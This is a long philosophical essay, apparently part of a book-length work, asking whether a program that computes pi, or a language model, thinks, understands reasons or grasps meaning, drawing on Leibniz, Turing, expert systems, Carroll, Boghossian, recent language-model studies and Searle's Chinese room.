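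Being unable to predict an output differs from being unable to explain it, although Turing mentioned the two together in 1948. A programmer who fully understands the pi program still can't say what its 700th digit will be without calculating it or looking it up. Turing saw that such surprise proves little. He wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him because he had worked out what to expect in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". He gave more weight to a machine that learns and then does something interesting that its teacher had not anticipated, and in 1951 he said he would be inclined to call that originating something.

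### Leibniz's mill

The intuition that a process can't be thinking if all its steps can be explained is much older than computers. In the *Monadology* (1714), the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. He said the visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that would explain a perception. He concluded that perception belongs to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to any machine.

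Failing to find an activity among the parts doesn't show that the whole isn't doing it. Leibniz had designed a calculating machine that could multiply and divide, so he didn't doubt that wheels could do arithmetic. When the ENIAC was computing pi in 1949, a visitor walking among its roughly 18,000 vacuum tubes would not have found one that was computing pi.

A defender of Leibniz can answer that the two cases differ. Someone who knew how all the tubes were connected could work out that the machine must produce the digits of pi, but on this view, no amount of information about parts pushing one another would let anyone work out that the mill sees red. This is a serious argument about conscious experience, but it has less force against a machine that merely reasons, if reasoning without experience is possible, because choosing a formula or rejecting a bad result looks more like computing pi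 than like seeing red.

The argument also applies to the brain. A visitor to an enlarged brain would find cells passing signals to each other, but no perception. Leibniz accepted this, since he did not think that matter perceives. But people who believe that brains think can't use the mill argument to show that machines don't.

They might say instead that a mind, unlike a machine, can't be completely described. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi said so at a seminar in Manchester in 1949, according to the notes that Jack Copeland edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Turing replied that people say the mind can't be specified only because nobody has specified it yet. He said it would be impossible to find out what program somebody had put into even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain. His reply shows that our present ignorance is no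 evidence that a mind can't be specified, though it doesn't show that anyone will ever specify one.

### Steps that are not themselves thinking

Daniel Dennett gave a more general answer in *Brainstorms* (1978). Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into smaller jobs, as if a homunculus, or little man, did each one. The ability remains unexplained if any homunculus needs all of it to do its job, but if each is less capable than the whole, the psychologist can divide its job in turn. Eventually the jobs are as simple as answering yes or no, and a machine can do them. GPS, for instance, found differences between two expressions, which a program can do by checking, place by place, whether two symbols are the same.

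An explanation of thinking that ended in steps requiring thought would leave some of the thinking unexplained, so a complete explanation must end in steps that aren't themselves thinking. Anyone who takes such steps as proof that no thinking occurred is assuming that thinking has no complete explanation, in people or in anything else. Leibniz could accept that conclusion because he believed that simple substances do the perceiving. Few people who make this objection to computers today would want to adopt his view.

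Turing made a related point at the Manchester seminar. He distinguished the method he consciously uses to add figures on a blackboard from the unconscious mechanism in his nerves. A complete description of the nerves would not show that he wasn't adding.

But Dennett's argument only removes an objection. Thermostats also have parts that don't think, and nobody concludes from this that thermostats think. Proudfoot and Copeland point out in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind* that rule-of-thumb programs and artificial neural networks also reduce to algorithms. At that level the pi program, GPS and a language model look alike, so we can only tell them apart by looking at how the simple steps fit together.

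### Two readers of the same calculation

Suppose Anna sees only the silent program's digits and has never heard of Machin's formula, while Ben has the logging program's table and the code. If ignorance of the rules makes a process count as thinking, the calculation is thinking for Anna but not for Ben, though both programs perform the same divisions. It would also stop being thinking for Anna if she learned the formula from a textbook.

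Some qualities, such as whether a joke is funny, do depend on the observer. But people usually mention thinking to explain how somebody arrived at an answer, and Anna's reading can't change how the program arrived at its digits last week. Proudfoot avoids the problem by choosing one kind of judge, but her schema can't determine whether this program thinks, since failing the imitation game leaves that question open.

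If a full explanation doesn't rule out that the program thinks, denying that it thinks requires another reason. Dennett's method suggests looking at the tasks between "compute pi" and the individual divisions. None of them involves choosing a method, noticing that a result looks wrong, or deciding what to do when no rule applies. When the last digit comes out as 7 instead of 6, the program doesn't detect the error. GPS at least had to try moves and reject some of them.

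The explanation does count against the pi program, then, because these jobs are missing from it. Ben can be sure they are missing only because his account is complete. If it were partial, the program might do them somewhere he hadn't looked.

This argument depends on a view about which jobs thinking requires, and decomposition can't supply that view. A programmer could add Ferguson's checks, then a second formula, then a routine for choosing between the two formulas. Each addition would slightly weaken the case against the program, with no obvious point at which that case fails. Someone who believes that careful division is already thinking will say that nothing was missing.

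### Tracing a language model

Nobody can yet give Ben's kind of account of a language model. Its developers write the procedure that trains it, but the training sets the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Turing allowed for this in 1950, when he said that engineers might build a working machine but be unable to describe its operation satisfactorily because their method was largely experimental. Under the Lovelace Test, this ignorance makes it easier for a machine to pass. An output that passes this year could fail next year, even if the model hasn't changed, because researchers have traced how the model produced it.

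Researchers have traced how one model adds two-digit numbers. It is much easier to believe that they discovered how the model adds than that they ended any thinking it did about sums, which they would have done if explained behaviour isn't thinking. The same would apply to neuroscientists who traced mental arithmetic in a human brain.

What researchers find when they trace a model's computation can still affect whether it counts as thinking. If the narrating model gives eight correct digits of pi and a trace shows that it retrieved a memorised string, it deserves no credit for calculating them. It deserves some credit if the trace shows that it compared two formulas and dropped the one that converges too slowly, even though every operation involved is multiplication or addition. "It only predicts the next piece of text" is true in both cases, so that description can't distinguish them.

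## Whether the program must grasp why each step is right

In step 7 of the pi log, the program subtracts 167,364, which is 40,000,000 divided by 239. The log doesn't show where 239 comes from. If the programmer had typed 238 by mistake, the program would have subtracted 168,067 and printed 3.1415224. The arithmetic in every line of the log would still be correct, but the result would be wrong from the fifth decimal place on. Someone who knew why Machin's formula is true could find the mistake without knowing any digits of pi. The program has no way to find it, and many people would say this is why it isn't thinking.

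### Where the 239 comes from

Feldman (2003), in *Computation of π*, proves the formula with two rules from school trigonometry, one for doubling an angle and one for subtracting angles:

tan 2θ = 2 tan θ / (1 − tan² θ)

tan(x − y) = (tan x − tan y) / (1 + tan x tan y)

Let β be arctan(1/5), the angle whose tangent is 1/5. It is about 11.3 degrees. Doubling it twice gives

tan 2β = (2/5) / (1 − 1/25) = 5/12

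tan 4β = (10/12) / (1 − 25/144) = 120/119

An angle of 45 degrees has a tangent of exactly 1. Since 120/119 is slightly more than 1, 4β is slightly more than 45 degrees, and Machin's second term removes the excess. Subtracting arctan(1/239) from 4β leaves an angle whose tangent is

(120/119 − 1/239) / (1 + 120/119 × 1/239) = 28,561/28,561 = 1

Other angles, such as 225 degrees, also have a tangent of 1. But 4β is only about 45.24 degrees, so the remaining angle must be 45 degrees, or pi/4 radians. Multiplying everything by 4 gives Machin's formula. With 238 in place of 239, the fraction would be 28,441/28,442, and the angle would be slightly too small.

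The odd divisors in the arctangent series come from integrating 1 − t² + t⁴ − … term by term. The integral of t², for example, is t³/3. Feldman also explains that it is safe to stop early because the terms shrink and alternate in sign, so the error is never larger than the first term left out. With six terms of one series and three of the other, he can guarantee that pi lies between 3.14159265 and 3.14159269.

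The log contains none of this proof. The fractions 5/12 and 120/119 don't appear in it, and the program never computes a tangent. Its programmer could make it print the whole proof after the last digit, but it would print the same proof even if the code mistakenly used 238 instead of 239.

### An oral examination

Turing suggested questioning a machine to find out whether it understands what it says. Jefferson had required that a machine write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already use a one-player version of the imitation game, the viva voce or oral examination, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

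In Turing's example, a machine has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick might not mind being compared to it. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. To reply like this, it has to connect the line with metre, people's feelings and the ordinary use of a phrase.

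An examiner in trigonometry could ask what should replace 1/239 if Machin's formula began with 1/4 instead of 1/5. Doubling the angle twice gives tangents of 8/15 and then 240/161, and the result exceeds 45 degrees by arctan(79/401), so the answer is 79/401. A pupil who understood Machin's proof could work this out in a few minutes, but one who had only memorized it might be stuck. Turing knew that a programmer could store some replies in advance, so his test works best when the examiner asks something that nobody could have foreseen. He thought that satisfactory answers over a long examination would make it hard to believe that the replies had been stored.

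### Programs that answered "why?"

By the early 1970s, a program could answer some questions about the reasons for its actions. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU moved toy blocks with a simulated robot arm and took orders and questions in typed English. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) prints a conversation in which a user has SHRDLU build a stack and later asks when it picked up a green pyramid. SHRDLU replies that it did so while stacking up a red cube, a large red block and a large green cube. When the user repeatedly asks why, SHRDLU answers that it picked up the pyramid "to get rid of it" and did that to clean off the red cube. It cleaned off the cube to put it on a large green cube, and it did that to build the stack, which it built "because you asked me to."

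SHRDLU could answer "why" questions because it divided each task into smaller goals and stored part of the resulting tree. It answered each "why" by moving one level up the tree. When the user asked why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, it found no such event in its memory and replied that it couldn't explain something that hadn't happened. A program with scripted explanations could have given a reason anyway, because it wouldn't have checked whether the event occurred.

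But the tree contained only purposes. The user also asked whether a pyramid can support another pyramid, and SHRDLU couldn't answer. Winograd explains that the system couldn't examine the details of its own programs, even though these determined what it could do. When the user then told it to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed.

A program that computes pi could also keep a tree of goals. The tree would record that the program divided by 3 to get the second term, computed the second term to find arctan(1/5), and found arctan(1/5) to compute pi, which a user had requested. The number 120/119 would not appear at any level, because the tree records what each step is for, not why the step achieves it.

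Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It had several hundred if-then rules and worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the conditions for it. Under one rule, if an organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and able to live without oxygen, that is evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. To use the rule, MYCIN had to establish each condition, either from other rules or by asking the doctor.

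When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could reply by typing WHY. In a sample session from an MIT course, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor types WHY, and the program restates this as asking why it is important to know that. MYCIN answered by displaying the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions it had already established, and the conclusion it would draw if the remaining conditions held. If the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up the chain of reasoning and displayed the rule that needed this conclusion. The HOW command moved down the chain, to the rules and facts behind a conclusion it had already reached.

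Clancey, Davis and Shortliffe, who worked on these commands, wanted MYCIN to use the same or similar knowledge as a doctor to reach similar answers, but they did not require it to imitate a doctor's reasoning. Clancey later found that the rules left out much of the doctors' knowledge.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

While trying to teach students with MYCIN, a medical expert system, William Clancey found that it could cite a rule without being able to give the reason for it. His 1983 article, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, examines what a student would need besides the rules. One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could not explain that tetracycline binds to growing teeth and can stain them permanently. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule, for instance if the infection is likely to kill the child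 and no other drug works.

Another rule, for meningitis, checked that the patient was over 17 before checking whether the patient was an alcoholic. This order keeps the doctor from being asked whether a toddler is an alcoholic, but the rule lists only the two conditions, not the reason for their order. Clancey concluded that the rules were a compressed form of what doctors know about diseases, and that only this deeper knowledge, which the rule writers had used but left out, could justify them.

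Swartout designed XPLAIN to keep the knowledge of why each step is right. One of its principles was that a program should lower the dose when a patient's condition makes a drug more dangerous. When asked why it lowered the digitalis dose for a patient with high calcium, it could cite the effect that calcium and digitalis share and the danger of a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

The reasons influenced the code XPLAIN wrote, since different facts would have led to different code. But the finished dosing program did not use those reasons, and it would give the same advice if somebody deleted the record. XPLAIN's reasons were also limited, because it could not explain why calcium affects the heart in this way unless a programmer had supplied that fact too.

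In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) says he once regarded the explanation of a rule as objective documentation of why it was correct. He now calls it a rationale after the fact, which helps people interpret and improve the rule but doesn't prove it right. As a student, he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He came to think a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

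### Achilles and the Tortoise

If the trouble is that reasons are missing from the rules, the obvious remedy is to add them. Lewis Carroll explained in 1895 why this can't go on for ever. In his short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles puts an argument to the Tortoise:

- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.
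- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and challenges Achilles to make him accept it. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, Achilles writes it in his notebook, and the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs him to grant D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator passes again some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps.

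Most philosophers conclude that a rule of inference has a different role from a premise. A new premise gives the Tortoise more to reason from, but he still has to do the reasoning. Similarly, a computer can store "divide the figure by 25" as an instruction or as text to print, and it does the division only if the words are an instruction in its code.

Lengthening the log to give the pi program a grasp of its reasons leads to the same regress. The programmer could add the tangent calculation, then a line stating that the formula follows from it, then a line stating that this follows too, and so on. The original program already goes from 1,280,000 and 3 to 426,666 without needing another line, which the Tortoise would not do. This is not enough to show that it infers the result, because a vending machine also goes from coins to chocolate this way, and nobody thinks it infers anything.

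### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?* (2014), the philosopher Paul Boghossian tried to explain what inference requires beyond one thought causing another. He imagined a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the man hasn't inferred the second from the first, because he doesn't regard his fun as evidence of suffering. Under what Boghossian calls the taking condition, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason.

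Ulf Hlobil pointed out that an account of inference should also explain what is badly wrong with saying, "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think that the streets are wet." If inferring involves taking the rain to be a reason, the speaker has contradicted himself.

However, the taking condition seems to bring back the regress from Carroll's story of the Tortoise. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing that they do. The thinker then believes Carroll's statement C instead of writing it in the notebook. If the thinker has to infer the conclusion from the premises and this belief together, the taking condition applies to that inference too and requires another belief, and so on without end.

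Boghossian answers that taking premises to support a conclusion is closer to following a rule than to holding another belief. He admitted that he couldn't analyse rule-following any further. If following a rule meant consulting it and working out what it requires, the working out would be another inference, which would require following another rule, and so on. John Broome's *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) analyses rule-following as a disposition to respond in a certain way, where the response also seems right to the person and they are open to correcting it. A disposition doesn't need a further premise to operate, so the regress doesn't start.

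Small children present a different difficulty. A child who knows a biscuit is in one of two boxes, and sees that the first is empty, will go to the second. She appears to have inferred where it is, but she may have no concept of a premise or of support. The ancient philosopher Chrysippus is supposed to have described a dog that did something similar. Where three paths met, it sniffed at two, found no scent and ran down the third without sniffing.

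A defender of the condition can say that the child and the dog do something simpler than inferring, though this sounds more plausible for the dog. Boghossian was writing about conscious human reasoning, so he doesn't have to count every clever transition in a mind as an inference. The defender could instead define taking loosely enough that a child can do it, perhaps just by finding the conclusion obvious given the empty box. But a looser definition might also be easier for a machine to meet.

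Some philosophers would drop the condition. Crispin Wright, replying to Boghossian in 2014, proposed that accepting the conclusion for the reason that one accepts the premises is enough for inference, without any separate attitude towards the link between them. Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way argued in *Against the Taking Condition* (2016) that the motivations for the condition are weak, and that inference can be something we actively do even if the condition is false. These philosophers still need to explain why the depressive is not inferring, since "for the reason that" must mean more than "because of".

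What a machine would need depends on which of these views is right. If taking is a belief, the machine needs an internal state that represents that the premises support the conclusion and helps bring the conclusion about. The pi program has no such state, though another program could have one. On Broome's view, the machine has to treat some steps as right and others as mistakes. The pi program fails this condition because it would carry on with 238. Whether anything can "seem right" to a machine may depend on whether it is conscious. If rule-following can't be analysed, as Boghossian suspected, it is hard to see what test could settle the matter for a machine, or for another person. Wright's view is the least demanding, since it doesn't require the machine to represent the link, but it does require something that counts as accepting a premise.

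On all of these views, stating a reason is not enough to satisfy the condition. Machin's proof, printed after the last digit, has no effect on the digits, so the program cannot have drawn its conclusion because of it. Suppose a language model works out 120/119, sees that this is just over 1, and uses the difference to find 1/239. When told to start from 1/4, it finds 79/401. Here the reason contributes to the result, provided that the written steps reflect what the model is doing, which needs separate testing. Failing to state a reason doesn't show that the condition is unmet, since people often infer correctly without being able to say why. A better question is whether a machine that can state a rule can also use it.

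### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly. The paper treats each way of understanding a concept as a function that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Anyone who answers the whole set correctly must understand the concept, provided they could misunderstand it only in the ways people do.

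The argument works for a language model only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. If they misunderstand in other ways, a model can pass the examination without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

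They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had them use the concepts they had defined correctly, with these results:

| Task | Average failure score | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | 1 is as bad as guessing, so about 27% of answers were wrong |
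| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% of answers were wrong |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% of answers were wrong |

In another test, a model produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own output in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. DeepSeek-R1's judgments matched its earlier output almost perfectly, but it got about half of the editing tasks wrong.

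The gap between 94% and these results is too wide to ignore, but the study didn't test people for comparison. It argues from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. Recognising a sunk cost fallacy in a stranger's Reddit post, one of the tasks, is harder than defining it, and many psychology students would presumably lose marks too. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't apply to current ones. The study does show that a correct definition was much weaker evidence of understanding in those models than it would be in a student. This supports asking follow-up questions after a good answer, as Turing's examiner does about winter's days.

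### The Tower of Hanoi

The comparison between stating and using can be more exact for a procedure, because every step is either right or wrong. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, used the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution for any number of disks n fits in a sentence: move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the n − 1 disks onto it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 8 disks need 255.

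The researchers gave the puzzle to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and analysed 25 attempts per model at each size. A simulator checked every move. Claude was almost perfect with 5 disks, but accuracy collapsed at around 8, where the first wrong move typically came after 40 or 50 moves. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before the 50th with 12, which is strange if it was following the same rule both times. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limits.

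Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm for the solution in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Having the rule in the prompt did not ensure that the models made the right move from each position, just as writing a rule in Achilles' notebook did not make the Tortoise accept the conclusion.

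But someone can understand a procedure and still make a mistake in carrying it out. Shanks understood division and still lost a zero. Someone who understood the three-part rule might well misplace a disk while writing out all 255 moves. The experiment did not include people. *The Illusion of Thinking* shows that the models couldn't execute the procedure reliably, which is a weaker claim than the title suggests.

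*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) soon replied that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial to choose. In preliminary testing, it reported, several models were very accurate when asked for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. But writing a program tests a different ability, because the model states the procedure and a computer carries it out. Shojaee and colleagues also pointed out that the models had probably seen such programs in training.

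*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) noted that the Apple researchers had also included unsolvable versions of River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents share a small boat. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs and replied that the models already failed with three, which can be solved in 11 crossings. They also removed the largest Hanoi puzzles in case the answers were too long for the models. The early errors support them on this point, because a model that goes wrong at move 40 hasn't run out of space.

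To show that supplying an algorithm doesn't help on other puzzles either, they repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. This test is less convincing than it looks, because the supplied algorithm requires the model to try every possible move and go back whenever it gets stuck. The models therefore had to carry out a search, which is much more work than copying out prescribed steps.

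By 2026, newer models did better than those in the Apple study. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes the earlier failures to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks instead that the study found how many steps those models had learned to follow, and that newer models can follow more steps but in most cases have probably still not learned the algorithm.

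Success at 8 or even 15 disks doesn't show whether a model has the rule or has only learned to continue sequences of a familiar length. If it has the rule, adding a disk should make the task longer but no single move harder, so errors per move should stay roughly constant. If it has only learned to continue familiar sequences, errors should become more frequent beyond the familiar length. Reliability is enough for someone who just needs the disks moved, and Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.

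### Proofs with every reason included

Machines now explain reasons best in mathematical proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, another mathematics system, relies on Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check them. Every step in a Lean proof has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A Lean proof of Machin's formula would justify the step from 5/12 to 120/119, and if someone changed 239 to 238, Lean would reject the proof. Lean also avoids the Tortoise's demand that rules be added as extra premises, because its basic rules are part of the checking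 program.

Few people would say that Lean grasps why a proof is right, since it only applies its rules. The case for the model that solved the unit distance problem is much better. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model couldn't have recited the argument from memory. Its solution is stronger evidence of grasping reasons than a correct definition of a haiku or a Tower of Hanoi program that appears in many textbooks.

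Even so, a proof can justify a result without showing how anyone found it. A model that planned the argument from the start could produce the same proof as one that tried thousands of approaches and kept the one that worked. Bubeck said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof, but Quanta Magazine notes that this was a rewritten summary that two human experts had produced with another model's help.

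Machin's formula has the same gap in its history, because it first appeared in print in 1706 without an explanation. Anyone can now check in a minute that the fraction comes to 28,561/28,561, but the check is the same whether Machin noticed that 120/119 is nearly 1 or tried fractions until one worked.

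## Whether the symbols must mean something to the program

A proof of Machin's formula consists of symbols, and a program could get every symbol right without any of them meaning anything to it. A schoolchild who writes "426,666" has a number in mind, whereas the pi program turns one pattern of voltages into another, and the people who read the printout interpret the result as a number. Some philosophers conclude that the program isn't thinking and isn't even dividing, however accurately it reports its divisions.

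### The Chinese room

The best-known argument for this view comes from the American philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate it answer no, though the story leaves this out. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they stored general information about restaurants.

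Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he returns answers, and the English rules the program. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also ask him questions in English about English stories. He answers these equally well, but he understands only the English stories.

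A computer running the same program has nothing that the man in the room lacks. Searle argued that if following the program doesn't make the man understand Chinese, running it doesn't make the computer understand it either. He claimed that no program is enough by itself to make a machine think, because a program handles symbols by their form, and form alone doesn't give them a meaning. A computer that receives "2 plus 2 equals?" will type "4", he wrote, but it "has no idea" that "4" means 4. He still accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do.

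Suppose the man says aloud what he does with every symbol, for example, "I found this shape in line 212 of the rules, so I copied out the three shapes printed beside it." A listener with the rule book could check the report and find it completely faithful. The man would also understand every word of it, which most people wouldn't claim of the logging program, but he still wouldn't know which shape means "hamburger".

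Someone outside might instead ask him, in Chinese, how he knew that the customer hadn't eaten. He might follow the rules and hand back characters meaning "People don't usually eat burnt food, and he left without paying". A Chinese reader would take this as an explanation, but the man wouldn't know that he had given one.

### Does a calculator add?

Fred Dretske applied a similar idea to arithmetic in *Machines and the Mental*, a 1985 lecture to the American Philosophical Association. He argued that even a calculator doesn't, strictly speaking, add.

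His main example, which Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (1989), quotes at length, is a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana in luggage. Some state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is nearby. In that sense the state means that marijuana is present, and it makes the tail move. But Dretske denied that the state's having this meaning explains the movement. When he himself smells marijuana and wags a finger, he does so because he thinks marijuana is there, so the meaning does help to explain what he does. He thought machines were like the dog. For a calculator, the argument runs as follows:

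1. To add is to do something with numbers, and not only with the marks that stand for them.
2. A system does something with numbers only if what its symbols stand for helps explain how it handles them.
3. The physical form of a calculator's symbols fully explains how it handles them, and what they stand for plays no part.
4. Therefore, a calculator doesn't add.

Step 1 of the pi log contains the figure 32,000,000. Readers who know about the multiplier of ten million read this as 3.2. Somebody else could read it as 32 million, or as a length of 3.2 metres measured in ten-millionths of a metre. The program would do the same divisions and print the same log in every case. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, also held that computers don't deal with numerical information in the true sense, because symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating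 them.

Many people would reject the argument at the start. *Interpretational Semantics* describes the usual view, that a device adds if the plus function describes what it does, meaning that when given numerals for any two numbers, it produces the numeral for their sum. By this standard, the pi program adds and divides. But a device could meet the standard without its numerals meaning anything to it, so the dispute is partly about the word "add", and settling it would not affect Dretske's main point.

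Beckermann objects to the second premise because he thinks people don't meet its requirement either. If the meaning of a sign could itself make someone shout "Fire!", that person would have to shout at every sign with the same meaning, including sentences in languages they had never learned. Dretske's own example of meaning affecting behavior was a doorbell, which people answer because they have learned that it rings when somebody is at the door. Beckermann replies with the example of a dog called Hasso, whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. If the owner starts ringing it when it rains instead, the bell then means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen.

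Beckermann concludes that the meaning somebody associates with a sign, rather than its actual meaning, affects behaviour. This preserves much of Dretske's distinction but groups the dog with people. The pi program remains in the other group, since it has never learned to associate anything with its numerals. A language model is harder to classify because it learns from examples.

Larry Hauser criticizes the third premise in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, the essay that opens Hauser and Rapaport (2005). Dretske required at least some of a machine's symbols to be actual signs of the things they signify. Nobody can see or touch a number, so for numerals the connection presumably comes through counting. Hauser points out that a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count breaths, or the carries in a mental sum. A calculator can likewise count key presses and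 its own loops. The pi program does something similar, since its divisor goes 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so tracks how many terms it has calculated. By Hauser's reasoning, the 9 in step 5 may mean something to the program. The running total doesn't count anything, so it would need to get its meaning some other way.

Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* quotes a later remark of Dretske's that a system has something approximating meaning only if it can get things wrong. It is hard to say what would make this program's count wrong. If a fault made the divisor jump from 5 to 9, the program would simply divide by the 9 in its memory. We would say that it had miscounted, but we would be judging it by what the programmer wanted.

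### Original and lent meaning

A red traffic light means "stop" only because people treat it that way, so its meaning is lent. A driver's belief that the light is red is about the light even if nobody interprets the driver's brain. The belief has original meaning, which is meaning for the system that has it. Searle held that computers have only lent meaning, which comes from the people who program and use them. He later tied original meaning closely to conscious experience, though a person could accept the distinction without that link.

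If the pi program lacks an understanding of its symbols, a step report can't supply it, because the program wouldn't understand the words in the report either. If "426,666" means nothing to the program, neither does "1,280,000 divided by 3 is 426,666". The programmer could add a glossary that defines 3 as the number of sides of a triangle, but then the program would need to know what a triangle is. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes this as a version of Stevan Harnad's grounding problem. Someone who tried to learn what words mean from a dictionary alone would go from one set of symbols to another and never get to the things they stand for.

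A programmer can switch a log from 1s and 0s to English by changing how the program prints. The English log seems to show more understanding because the reader already knows what the words mean.

So the meaning would have to come from somewhere else, and critics of the Chinese room have made several suggestions about where.

### The system as a whole

In the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. That system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

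This answer assumes that a person understands whatever any part of him understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Jack Copeland questioned that assumption. He suggested that modules in our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most people who catch one couldn't solve those equations themselves. David Cole imagined the people outside asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The rules would produce answers, but they wouldn't give Searle's height or what he ate. Anyone who understood the questions would therefore be someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether anyone does.

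Searle complained that the reply's defenders simply insist that the system understands. By the same reasoning, he said, his stomach might understand something, since it takes things in, processes them and can be described as running a program. He was right that the reply gives no reason to believe that the system understands. But it does show that his argument fails as a proof, because the man's report that he understands nothing is evidence about the man, not about the whole system.

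Looking at the whole system doesn't help much with the pi program, because nothing in that system, including the processor, memory, code and printer, has to do with circles. A language model that can discuss hamburgers, breakfast and pi is a more plausible candidate for understanding, but the systems reply provides no way to tell which systems understand.

### A body and senses

Other critics agreed that a computer shut in a room can't understand, and proposed putting it in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor replied that even if a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world,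 it doesn't follow that every kind is wrong.

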